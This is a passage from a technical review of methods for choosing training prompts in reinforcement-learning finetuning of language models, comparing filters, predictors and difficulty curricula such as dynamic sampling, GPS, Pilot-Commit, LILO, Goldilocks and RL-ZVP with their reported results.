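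GRESO treats runs of failures and runs of successes the same way, except for the value of a. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models how a prompt moves between three states (unsolved, partly solved and fully solved). A hidden Markov model estimates the probability of moving between these states and uses the estimates to forecast a prompt's state when it hasn't been observed. When a prompt is used in training, its responses reveal its state, and the model updates its estimates. Between appearances, the model projects the forecast forward and gradually gives old evidence less weight. At every step, the trainer selects the prompts with the highest forecast probability of being partly solved.

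The method matched or exceeded dynamic sampling's accuracy with substantially fewer responses in tests on competition maths, a number puzzle called Countdown, and geometry problems with diagrams.

### Predicting without a history

A method that relies on each prompt's own history works only if the prompt comes up more than once. In Koyluoglu's runs of 250 steps, each prompt in the pool came up 0.03 to 0.21 times on average, so a rule like GRESO's would almost never have had a history to use. The alternative is to learn from some prompts and predict for others.

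In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a small network called GPS to predict a prompt's success rate from a numerical representation of its text and a summary of the whole training history. When the model begins to solve one kind of problem, the predicted success rate can rise for similar problems it has never tried. The trainer then picks a batch that favours intermediate predicted success rates and avoids prompts too similar to one another. Qu and colleagues prove that the best predictor using the full history is at least as accurate as the best one using only a prompt's own history. A real network may fall short of the best predictor, so experiments are still needed to show a gain.

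On maths and logic tasks, GPS matched or beat methods that select prompts by generating responses first, and it used up to 69% fewer responses. Qu and colleagues also report that GPS trained up to 2.0 times as fast as uniform sampling. GPS doesn't generate extra responses at each step, so if it needs fewer steps than uniform sampling, it also needs fewer responses, in roughly the same proportion.

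Zhao and colleagues use BERT, an older and much smaller text model, as the predictor. For the first 100 steps, it only learns from the scores that ordinary GRPO produces. After that, the trainer keeps only prompts with a predicted success rate between 0.2 and 0.8. This band is narrower than it needs to be to avoid unanimous groups. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.15 still has a 73% chance of producing a mixed group of eight, but the trainer would reject it even if the prediction were exact.

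When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained for 1,000 steps on the DAPO problems, GRPO averaged 37.9% on five maths benchmarks and took 528 GPU hours. Full DAPO reached 39.8% in 905 hours. GRPO with the predictor reached 39.4% in 530 hours, and DAPO with the predictor in place of dynamic sampling reached 40.3%, also in 530 hours. The comparison between the two versions of DAPO is the most informative because they differ only in how they avoid unanimous groups. The predictor cut GPU hours by 41% with no loss of accuracy. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the predictor improved on plain GRPO by 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the dataset.

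A predictor can also use a language model's internal activations instead of the prompt's text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a probe, a simple predictor attached to one layer of a model, to estimate how useful a task would be for training. The estimate is used to reward a second model for writing new tasks, rather than to skip prompts in a fixed pool. This saves having a solver attempt each task. The model that supplies the activations stays frozen, so the task writer can't raise its reward by changing that model. In this work, a probe's accuracy and calibration weren't enough to predict whether training on its rewards would succeed.

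### Thompson-sampled selection

Koyluoglu's method estimates how much scores vary for bins of prompts instead of individual prompts. Before training, the model answers every prompt eight times, and the trainer sorts the prompts into nine bins by number of correct answers, from zero to eight. For each bin, the algorithm tracks an estimate of the standard deviation of scores across a prompt's responses, and how uncertain that estimate is. It fills each place in the batch by Thompson sampling. It draws a random plausible value of the standard deviation for each bin, then picks a random prompt from the bin with the highest draw. A bin with an uncertain estimate sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm continues to sample from it.

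After training on a prompt, the algorithm moves the bin's estimate towards the spread it observed. Every estimate starts at 0.30. With Koyluoglu's settings, one evenly split group raises it to about 0.34, and a unanimous group lowers it to about 0.23. The estimate for an unused bin becomes more uncertain at every step, so the algorithm can again select prompts that were once too hard.

Koyluoglu compared this method with uniform sampling in ten combinations of prompts per step and responses per prompt, tuning the learning rate separately for each method and running two random seeds per setting. The new method removed between 55% and 96% of the unanimous groups. Its best accuracy was 42.9%, compared with 41.6% for uniform sampling and 37.5% before training, so its gain from training was about a third larger. DAPO needed 2.1 times as many responses to reach the same accuracy. The new method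 also matched uniform sampling's best accuracy on a coding task with 63% as many responses, and its final score on a research-agent task with 45% as many.

These counts exclude the initial sorting, which took eight answers to each of 37,970 problems. That is about 304,000 responses, more than nine times the 32,000 in the largest training run. The sorting can be worthwhile if many runs share the same starting model and pool, as Koyluoglu's did, or if someone has already published success rates for the model. For a single short run, it would cancel the saving. Koyluoglu also found that choosing prompts once, before training, recovered half to two-thirds of the gain, which means that much of the benefit came from the initial measurement rather than from updating the estimates.

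*CERO* (2026) varies both which prompts to use and how many responses each one gets. To test whether prediction finds mixed groups, it includes a separate experiment with a control that kept the same group sizes and sampling schedule but assigned the prompts at random. The share of mixed groups was a modest 4.6 percentage points higher with prediction than in the control.

### A trial training run

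Two prompts with the same success rate today can diverge later. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, look for prompts that training will move out of the all-wrong range without making them too easy. Their method, Aperture, uses the word "probe" for a short trial training run, not for a reading of activations. They train a copy of the model on 512 prompts for six epochs, then estimate the success rate of every prompt in the pool before and after, using four responses each time. With p₀ the earlier rate, p₁ the later one and groups of size G, a prompt whose success rate rises gets the score

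[1 − p₁ᴳ − (1 − p₁)ᴳ] × [(1 − p₀)ᴳ − (1 − p₁)ᴳ].

The score multiplies the chance of a mixed group after the trial by the drop in the chance that every response is wrong. With groups of eight, a prompt whose success rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.412, while one whose rate rises from 0.55 to 0.92 scores only 0.001, despite the larger improvement. Prompts with falling success rates score zero. The main run selects prompts partly by this score and partly at random.

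On the DAPO maths problems, with three seeds, Qwen3-1.7B reached 37.7% with uniform GRPO, 38.5% with dynamic sampling, 38.2% with a GRESO-style filter and 39.5% with Aperture. Combining Aperture with dynamic sampling gave 40.1%. The methods ranked in the same order on a model with 4 billion parameters. Unlike DAPO's dynamic sampling, the baseline here redraws responses to the same prompt instead of moving on to another.

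On the smaller model, Aperture matched the best accuracy of uniform sampling after 68.5% of the training steps, a saving of 31.5%. The trial run and the two rounds of measurement used as many responses as another 14.7% of the main run, so the saving in responses was about 17%.

### A few trial responses, then the rest

Predictions can be wrong or out of date, and generating a full group to check them takes a lot of compute. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise called Pilot-Commit. The current model starts with three times as many prompts as the batch needs and generates a few trial responses to each. The trainer keeps the prompts with a trial success rate between 0.125 and 0.75, then generates the remaining responses for up to a full batch of them. The update also uses the trial responses to the kept prompts.

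Kim and colleagues made the limits lopsided because they expect a prompt with rare successes to move towards p = 0.5 as the model improves, whereas a nearly solved prompt has already passed it. A prompt that fails the lower limit can return in the next epoch, but one that the model solves in every trial leaves the pool. To save time, the system runs the trials for one step alongside the full allocation for the previous one, and stores surplus prompts for up to four steps. Some responses therefore come from a slightly older version of the model.

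Kim and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and counted how many responses each method needed to reach a target accuracy, usually the best that GRPO achieved. The step counts below follow from dividing those totals by the cost of a step:

| Model and target accuracy | Method | Responses per step | Steps to target | Responses to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
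| Qwen3-8B-Base, 47.3% | GRPO | 8,192 | 190 | 1.56 million |
| | DAPO | 24,576 | 110 | 2.70 million |
| | Pilot-Commit | 12,288 | 85 | 1.04 million |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 44.0% | GRPO | 16,384 | 975 | 15.97 million |
| | DAPO | 49,152 | 855 | 42.02 million |
| | Pilot-Commit | 24,576 | 430 | 10.57 million |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, DAPO was 1.7 times as fast as GRPO in training steps but needed 1.7 times as many responses. Pilot-Commit beat GRPO on both measures. DAPO needed so many responses partly because the set-up always generates three times the batch size. The original dynamic sampling rule stops when the batch is full, so it would generate fewer responses whenever more than a third of groups are mixed.

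These runs used 64 or 128 responses per prompt, an unusually large number. With 16 responses per prompt, the saving over GRPO was about 30% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 25% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but only about 2% for the smallest and largest models. At that setting, half the allocation goes to trials, so each step requires twice as much sampling as a GRPO step. None of these figures measure time in hours.

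Other methods sample extra responses for the prompts that Pilot-Commit would abandon. In an example from *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026), four questions share 16 responses. The two questions that already have a correct and an incorrect response stop at two each, and the others get five and seven in the hope of finding the missing outcome. This keeps more hard and easy prompts, but it can use many responses on a prompt that the model has no chance of solving. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, 2026) instead changes the advantage so that unanimous groups also provide a signal.

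### Dropping groups that are only nearly unanimous

The method in RAGEN-2 also removes mixed groups with little reward variance. Wang and colleagues divide the task gradient into useful signal and noise from sampling and the environment. They found that prompts with almost no reward variance could still have a sizeable task gradient, which they attribute mostly to noise.

Wang and colleagues' filter ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the batch's total variance. Suppose each prompt in a batch gets a group of eight responses. Four groups are split evenly between correct and incorrect, one has a single correct response, and three are unanimous. With a share of 90%, the filter keeps only the four evenly split groups. They report better task performance with the filter in planning, maths, web navigation and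 code execution. The filter runs after all the responses have been generated, so it doesn't reduce generation within a step.

The argument about noise is qualitatively right, but its strength depends on the run. With right-or-wrong scores and no regularisation, the average update from a group is proportional to p(1 − p), and its random error is roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)/G), so the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly proportional to √(G p(1 − p)). At p = 0.1 this ratio is 60% of its value at p = 0.5, so such groups are still useful. The case for dropping them is stronger when the run uses a KL penalty or the environment adds its own randomness.

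*AgriManager* (2026), which trains models to manage simulated crops, shows how the filter can leave a run with nothing to learn from. Doing nothing earns a small, steady reward, while adding any input costs money before the harvest improves. Once all four responses to a prompt do nothing, they earn identical rewards and the filter removes the group. If this happens to every prompt for five steps in a row, training stops. Uniform sampling wouldn't have helped, since GRPO gets no signal from those groups either, but dynamic sampling could keep generating responses indefinitely.

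PODS, a method from 2025, selects responses instead of prompts. It generates a large group and trains only on the subset whose scores vary most. If three of 16 responses are correct and the trainer wants a subset of four, the most varied choice is two correct and two incorrect. The update needs less memory and computation because it covers four responses instead of 16. Kim and colleagues point out that this kind of filtering can improve the update but doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate responses.

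### Does filtering bias training?

Training on a filtered set of prompts may no longer follow the gradient of the average success rate over the whole pool. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises this objection to DAPO, arguing that hard and easy prompts are likely to produce unanimous groups, so discarding those groups biases training towards a narrow range of medium difficulty.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, however, dynamic sampling adds no such bias. Let u be the contribution of one group to the update, and q the share of groups that are mixed. A unanimous group has u = 0, so the average over mixed groups is

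E[u | mixed] = E[u]/q.

Discarding unanimous groups makes the average update larger but leaves its direction unchanged, as long as there is no KL penalty and every group counts equally. DAPO weights groups by their length in tokens, so its groups count only approximately equally. Dynamic sampling is in effect ordinary GRPO with a batch that grows until it contains enough mixed groups. This makes the update less noisy, and a larger batch with the unanimous groups masked would have the same benefit.

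Redrawing the same prompt until its group is mixed changes the direction of the average update, because it divides each prompt's average contribution by that prompt's chance of producing a mixed group. With groups of eight, a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 counts 13 times as much as under ordinary GRPO, while a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 counts almost the same.

Selecting a band of success rates also shifts the training mix toward harder prompts. With eight trial responses, Pilot-Commit's limits keep a prompt with a true success rate of 0.1 about 57% of the time, but one at 0.9 only 19% of the time, even though both have the same outcome variance. Kim and colleagues write that their method preserves the training objective, which is true of the formula for each prompt but not of the mix of prompts the trainer applies it to.

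In principle, the trainer can correct the bias by dividing each prompt's contribution by its chance of selection, provided every prompt has some chance. This works for Aperture, which does a quarter of its sampling uniformly, but not for a method that always takes the highest-ranked prompts. Ellison and colleagues don't apply the correction, and most trainers would have little reason to, because they want good performance on new problems and the original pool is usually whatever problems were available. The bias matters more if the pool's proportions reflect what users will ask, or if the filter permanently excludes problems that the model could later have learned to solve.

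## Does training at intermediate difficulty speed up learning?

Excluding unanimous groups removes only the easiest and hardest prompts. Many researchers go further and claim that a trainer should prefer prompts with success rates near 0.5, and should keep updating the selection as the model improves. With groups of 16, for example, a filter against unanimous groups usually keeps a prompt with a success rate of 0.1, but a trainer aiming for 0.5 would skip it.

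The idea has a precedent in education, where the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development" covers tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for a learner. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied a version of it to agents that learn to reach many goals. They defined "Goals of Intermediate Difficulty" as those for which the agent's success rate in the previous round of training fell between a minimum and a maximum. A second network learned to generate more of these goals for the agent to practise. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes intermediate difficulty as a proxy, which designers use in the hope that quick progress on such goals will eventually improve overall performance.

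### When p(1 − p) equals the expected improvement

A minimum and a maximum need tuning for each domain. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a score derived from a very simple learning problem.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions, one of which always earns a reward of 1 and the other nothing. The agent has one adjustable parameter per action and picks the right action with probability p. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with no baseline. A failed attempt earns zero, so it changes nothing. A successful attempt raises the parameter of the right action by η(1 − p) and lowers the other by the same amount, where η is the learning rate. Tzannetos and colleagues define improvement as the total distance that the parameters move towards those of an optimal policy.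 A success happens with probability p, so the expected improvement is

p × 2η(1 − p) = 2ηp(1 − p).

This is proportional to the outcome variance, and picking the task with p nearest 0.5 maximises it.

The derivation also covers tasks that no policy can always solve. If the best attainable success rate is p*, the expected improvement becomes 2ηp(1 − p/p*), which peaks at p = p*/2. A task with p* = 0.6 is most useful when the agent's success rate p is 0.3. At p = 0.6 the agent has nothing left to learn from the task, although the outcome variance p(1 − p) is still 0.24.

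The result also assumes that practising one task has no effect on the others, whereas people train language models on a set of problems because they expect the learning to transfer. Another assumption is that failures carry no information, but GRPO learns from failures as well as successes. The peak also depends on how improvement is measured. In the same two-action problem, the expected gain in p is proportional to [p(1 − p)]², which also peaks at 0.5. The expected gain in log p, which gives more weight to raising low success rates, is proportional to p(1 − p)² and peaks at one third.

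Tzannetos and colleagues tested the score on simulated control tasks and grid puzzles. The table gives the average reward after a million training steps on two of them:

| How the trainer picks tasks | Steering a point through a gate | Grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| High p(1 − p), measured with extra attempts | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| High p(1 − p), predicted by the agent's value network | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.36 | 0.64 |
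| Favouring easy tasks | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Favouring hard tasks | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Measuring success rates directly required extra attempts, which brought the total to about 17 million steps on the first task and 34 million on the second. Estimating them with the value network required no extra steps and still beat uniform sampling on both tasks, though the confidence intervals on the first task are wide.

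### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, used the same score in unsupervised environment design, where an algorithm chooses or builds the simulated levels that an agent trains on. Most leading methods in this field look for levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible. Nobody can compute regret exactly in a complex environment, so these methods approximate it.

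Rutherford and colleagues checked two common approximations on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator, spread evenly across success rates. One had no correlation with p(1 − p), and the other had a weak one. Both gave high scores to levels the agent could already solve, so agents trained with them spent much of their time on those levels.

Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), ranks levels by p(1 − p) directly. By default, the agent attempts 5,000 random levels and the algorithm stores the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 updates, half the training levels come from this store and half are new random ones. The agent then attempts another 5,000. SFL outperformed the regret-based methods and training on purely random levels in four environments.

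Rutherford and colleagues also give an intuitive reason for the formula. They treat p as the chance of a useful success and 1 − p as the room for improvement, so the product is the expected improvement. This is strictly true only if a single success closes the whole gap.

### Training language models on the top-ranked questions

LILO, the method of Foster and colleagues, is stricter than SFL because it trains only on top-ranked questions. The model usually attempts each candidate question eight times, and LILO keeps the quarter of questions with the highest p(1 − p). It rescores questions at every step because storing high-scoring questions and rarely refreshing them caused heavy overfitting.

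Foster and colleagues added LILO to three algorithms. VinePPO is a version of PPO that estimates the value of a partial response by sampling many completions. ORZ57K is a mixed collection of 57,000 questions.

| Algorithm | Training questions | Final accuracy without LILO | Final accuracy with LILO | Speed-up in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
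| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The speed-up compares how many steps training took with and without LILO to reach the best accuracy achieved without it. This doesn't account for LILO generating about four times as many responses per step in the PPO and GRPO runs. To reach the same accuracy, PPO with LILO needed about 1.6 times as many responses as PPO alone on MATH, and GRPO with LILO needed about 2.7 times as many as GRPO alone on ORZ57K. LILO could still save time, because updating the model took longer than generating responses. It lengthened a PPO step from 220 to 280 seconds, so taking 2.5 times fewer steps would roughly halve the training time. VinePPO already generates so many responses that LILO added only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second step.

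Uniform sampling is the only comparison, so the gains could come from choosing questions near p = 0.5 or just from dropping those that the model always or never solves. Another experiment showed that high variance isn't enough to guarantee large gains. Foster and colleagues took Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and continued training it on the same dataset. LILO still found plenty of high-variance questions, but accuracy barely improved.

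### Narrowing the band

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, ran a comparison that comes closer to separating these explanations. The model generates 16 responses to each prompt, starting with the prompts it has seen least often, and the trainer keeps a prompt's responses only if their success rate falls within a chosen band. This continues until the batch has 16 prompts. Using a band that excludes only success rates of 0 and 1 is dynamic sampling. Narrower bands test whether success rates closer to 0.5 help further.

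Accuracy is the average over five maths benchmarks:

| Groups kept | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 39.6% |
| Mixed groups only | 27.3% | 39.9% |
| Success rate between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4% | not tested |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8% | not tested |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1% | 41.8% |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9% | not tested |

Excluding unanimous groups accounts for 1.0 of the 3.8 points gained with the 0.3–0.7 band on the smaller model, and 0.3 of the 2.2 points gained on the larger one. At face value, most of the gain on both models came from concentrating on examples of intermediate difficulty.

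The individual differences are noisy, however. Removing only the all-wrong groups lowered the smaller model's average to 24.9%, and removing only the all-correct ones lowered it to 24.2%, but removing both raised it. Unanimous groups have almost no effect on a GRPO update (they have some because these runs also gave small rewards for format and language), so swings of one or two points are probably due to chance. The steady rise in the average as the band narrows is stronger evidence than any single row.

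One-sided bands also did worse than plain GRPO. For example, accepting every success rate below 0.6 gave 25.8%, and accepting every rate above 0.4 gave 23.8%.

Narrow bands reject many suitable prompts. Even if a prompt's true success rate is 0.5, its observed rate across 16 responses has only a 55% chance of falling between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 92% for the 0.3–0.7 band. With the narrowest band, the model passed plain GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half the steps and in less time, but the whole run took longer because it needed many more responses.

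Bae and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the band as well. They consider the policy that would be optimal under a KL penalty of strength β, and claim that the KL divergence of the starting policy from it is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). The exact divergence for right-or-wrong scores is

log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β.

At β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the divergence is about 4.3, well below the claimed minimum of 12.5. The variance formula approximates the divergence only when β is large. At β = 0.1, the divergence is largest near p = 0.1. The distance to an optimal policy also doesn't determine how much a training step will achieve, so the support for intermediate difficulty here comes from the experiments.

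A fixed band of success rates selects different prompts as the model trains. Bae and colleagues tested frozen copies of the model from before and after training on the batches from one run. Both copies had lower success rates on the later batches, while the model in training continued to solve about half of each batch. Updating the selection seemed to help. Applying the 0.2–0.8 band during training gave 29.8%, while using it once to choose prompts in advance gave 26.3% with the starting model's success rates and 28.4% with a stronger model's.

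### Predicting the spread instead of the success rate

Predicting success rates takes fewer responses than measuring them, but *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) explains that a prediction of 0.5 can be misleading. Suppose a predictor can't distinguish between two equally common kinds of question, one that the model solves 10% of the time and another that it solves 90% of the time. The most accurate prediction for both is 0.5, so the trainer ranks them as ideal. Their actual outcome variance is 0.09, rather than the 0.25 implied by the prediction, and 19% of their groups of 16 responses would be all correct or all incorrect.

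In general, let μ be the average success rate of the questions that look alike to the predictor, and τ² the variance of their success rates. Their average outcome variance is

μ(1 − μ) − τ².

A predictor of success rates learns only μ, so it misses τ². Goldilocks avoids this by predicting the standard deviation of a group's scores. In the example, both kinds of question produce groups whose scores are mostly or all the same, so the predictor learns to predict a low standard deviation for both.

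The predictor is a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that takes the question as input. For each place in the batch, it scores eight random candidate questions. The trainer picks the highest-scoring one 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so that the predictor keeps learning about questions it might have scored too low. The predictor trains on the results of the 128 most recent questions.

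Mahrooghi and colleagues trained five models on OpenMathReasoning, a set of more than three million problems, where a model rarely sees the same question twice. Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL) is a similar method that predicts success rates and picks problems with predicted rates near 0.5. All methods had eight GPUs, and those with a predictor used one of them to run it.

| Model | GRPO | PCL | Goldilocks | Steps saved by Goldilocks in matching GRPO |
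|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 49% |

Goldilocks consistently outperformed GRPO across four seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaging 44.5% compared with 40.3%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PCL kept the average score closer to 0.5, but Goldilocks produced far fewer groups in which the responses were all correct or all incorrect, as the theory predicts. So an average score near 0.5 doesn't show that the selected questions are of intermediate difficulty.

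On Polaris, a set of about 50,000 problems, Goldilocks again beat GRPO on all five models, by 0.3 to 4.5 points. Problems recur more often in this smaller set, which suits history-based methods. One of these, MoPPS, beat Goldilocks on the largest model, 38.9% to 36.0%, but not on the other four.

These results don't establish how much p = 0.5 itself matters. The target is zero for every unanimous group and at least 0.24 for every mixed group of 16, so a predictor can do well largely by recognising unanimous groups. The experiments don't include a comparison with dynamic sampling, which would help separate the effect of favouring p near 0.5 from the effect of avoiding unanimous groups.

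The model being trained can also predict reward variance itself. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, give the model recent prompts with their measured reward variances and ask it to estimate the variance of new ones. The model then trains on the prompts with the highest estimates and is rewarded for accurate estimates. They report that total training was up to 2.1 times faster, with the estimates adding about 3.9% to the time per step.

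### Moving to harder bands

If prompts with success rates around 0.5 are best, a trainer should keep choosing prompts in that band as the model improves. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, compared this with a curriculum that moves the band towards lower success rates.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K with eight responses per question and one question per update. The staged curriculum has five overlapping bands, each of which admits only questions with a certain number of correct responses out of eight. From easiest to hardest, the ranges are five to seven (B1), four to six (B2), three to five (B3), two to four (B4) and one to three (B5). The model always generates a new group of eight responses before the trainer decides whether to use the question.

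For each band, Li and colleagues set aside 128 questions and tested the model on them every 50 updates. A result counted as an improvement only if it beat the previous best by more than about one percentage point, the size of the random variation between repeated tests. After 100 updates without improvement, training moved to the next band, starting from the best checkpoint so far.

One control used ordinary GRPO, and another used the medium band, B3, for the whole run. The third went through all the questions once, from easy to hard, as ranked by the starting model's success rates. Each method used the same three seeds.

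| Method | Average test accuracy | Choice of checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.4% | Best test result |
| Fixed medium band (B3) | 64.5% | Best test result |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% | Best test result |
| Staged curriculum, B4 | 65.9% | Best result on the 128 questions |
| Staged curriculum, 100 updates into B5 | 64.1% | Set in advance |

The fixed medium band was no better than ordinary GRPO in final accuracy, though it may have been faster. It peaked after 450 to 700 updates, whereas a full pass of GRPO takes 7,473 steps. Those update counts exclude groups that the model generated and the trainer rejected.

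In B4, the staged curriculum beat the fixed band on every seed, by 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1 points. These gains are more convincing because the controls were scored at the checkpoints with their best test results, which gave them an advantage. In the run with a detailed record, the staged model had reached only 64.0% by the end of B3, then rose to 65.6% in B4, passing the fixed band's best result of 64.6%.

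However, the staged curriculum also begins with easier questions and repeatedly returns to its best checkpoint, while the fixed band does neither. No run used B4 from the start, so the results can't distinguish the benefit of gradually increasing difficulty from that of simply training on somewhat harder questions.

The easy-to-hard order gives cleaner evidence that timing matters. It used the same questions as ordinary GRPO, kept the unanimous groups, and scored about 0.8 points higher on every seed. Its difficulty estimates were badly out of date by step 5,500. The starting model had an average success rate of 40% on the next 500 questions, but the current model solved them in 56% of attempts.

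Li and colleagues also followed 1,495 questions through an ordinary GRPO run. Of the 270 that began in the medium band, 56 were in it at the end. Some of this movement must be sampling error, since an estimate from 32 responses has a standard error of about 0.09 at p = 0.5. More than 80% of questions that left a band later returned to it at least once. The overall ranking changed much less, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last measurements, which may be why the outdated order still worked.

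These results seem to conflict with those of Bae and colleagues, whose fixed bands clearly beat both plain GRPO and dynamic sampling. The conflict may arise because a medium band speeds up learning but doesn't raise the accuracy a model can eventually reach. GSM8K also left little room for any method to stand out, since the model started at 61.4% and plain GRPO added only three points.

The gains from harder questions stopped at B5, where accuracy had fallen by between 1.3 and 2.2 points on every seed after 100 updates. Li and colleagues attribute this to excessive difficulty, but the model may have been deteriorating under continued training, whatever the band. In their records, performance on the B4 test questions had already dropped by 9 and 12 points on two of the three seeds within 100 updates of its peak, while the model was still training in B4. Li and colleagues returned to the best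 checkpoint, which hid the drop.

### Can the model still learn?

A study outside language models shows how such a decline can limit a curriculum. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on physics puzzles for two billion steps. Agents trained with an adaptive curriculum called Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) earned higher rewards than agents trained on random levels, but they had larger gradients, less varied internal representations, and value networks that were worse at ranking outcomes. In the most complex puzzles, PLR continued to favour levels that the agent rarely solved.

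Obando-Ceron and colleagues then kept the curriculum rules the same and changed only how the agent learned. They limited the size of its parameters and had the value network predict a distribution over possible returns instead of a single number. These changes improved performance under PLR, SFL and ACCEL, a method that edits existing levels to make new ones. When they extended PLR training on the simplest puzzles to five billion steps, the ordinary agent's rewards declined while the modified agent's continued to rise.

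The better results didn't depend on consistently higher outcome variance. With the stabilised agent, the average p(1 − p) of PLR's levels was similar on small puzzles, higher on medium ones and lower late in training on large ones. The stabilising changes also helped agents that trained on random levels, so the instability isn't specific to adaptive curricula. The experiments don't prove which internal change caused the decline.

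GRPO has no value network, so only part of this remedy could apply to the language-model experiments. Still, a plateau or fall in accuracy doesn't show that the questions have become too hard. To test whether the B5 questions are too hard, a trainer would need to compare a run that moves to B5 with one that stays in B4 for the same number of updates, and repeat both with a more stable learner.

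## Do prompts with little or no variance still matter?

Even if high-variance prompts speed up learning, low-ranked prompts can still matter, because their outcomes may vary occasionally or start to vary once the model improves. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* traces 156 prompts labeled "unlearnable" through five GRPO runs of 120 steps. About 32% of their groups of eight were mixed, compared with 47% for prompts labeled "learnable", and all 156 produced at least one mixed group.

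Some prompts do produce nearly the same outcome every time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO training on 190 MATH problems, for each of which 512 responses from a small maths model were all correct or all incorrect. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. GRPO therefore learns almost nothing from such prompts, but a different algorithm might learn something.

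### Rewarding and penalising unanimous groups

Le's method, RL-ZVP, appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference. It treats mixed groups exactly as GRPO does, but it also rewards all-correct groups and penalises all-wrong ones. The size of the reward or penalty depends on token entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. If Hₜ is the entropy at position t of a response, the advantage of the token there is

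- α Hₜ in an all-correct group
- −α (H_max − Hₜ) in an all-wrong group

where H_max is the highest entropy anywhere in that response and α is a constant, usually 0.1. Suppose H_max is 3. In an all-correct group, the most uncertain token gets an advantage of +0.3, and a token the model was sure of gets 0. In an all-wrong group, the uncertain token gets 0 and the sure one gets −0.3. High-entropy tokens often mark points where the reasoning could branch. Le's aim is to reinforce these choices when the answer is right, and to leave them open for another attempt when it is wrong.

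A simpler version, with a fixed advantage of +c or −c for every token, shows what a unanimous group can teach. All-correct groups occur with probability pᴳ and all-wrong ones with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. Log-probability gradients average zero, so p s₊ and −(1 − p)s₋ both equal ∇p. On average, the unanimous groups therefore contribute

c [pᴳ⁻¹ + (1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹] ∇p.

This update points in the direction that raises the success rate, but so does the average update from mixed groups. The fixed reward mainly gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. It also adds noise, because the group contains no opposite outcome to offset whatever its responses happen to share. If p is exactly 0 or 1, ∇p is zero, so the update is only noise.

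Le trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH and Qwen3-8B-Base on the harder DAPO problems. Between 30% and 99% of the groups in a batch were unanimous. Accuracy here is the average over six maths benchmarks (Minerva, AMC23, MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench), with eight attempts at each question. All the runs below made the same number of updates:

| Method | Responses, 1.7B model (GRPO = 1) | Accuracy, 1.7B model | Responses, 8B model (GRPO = 1) | Accuracy, 8B model |
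|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 31.1% | 1.0 | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling | 2.5 | 32.9% | 5.3 | 49.6% |
| GRESO | 1.6 | 32.4% | 4.0 | 49.0% |
| RL-ZVP | 1.0 | 33.9% | 1.0 | 55.1% |

RL-ZVP beat GRPO by 2.8 points on the smaller model and 5.2 on the larger one. It also beat both filtering methods while generating fewer responses. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 8.6 points, on OlympiadBench.

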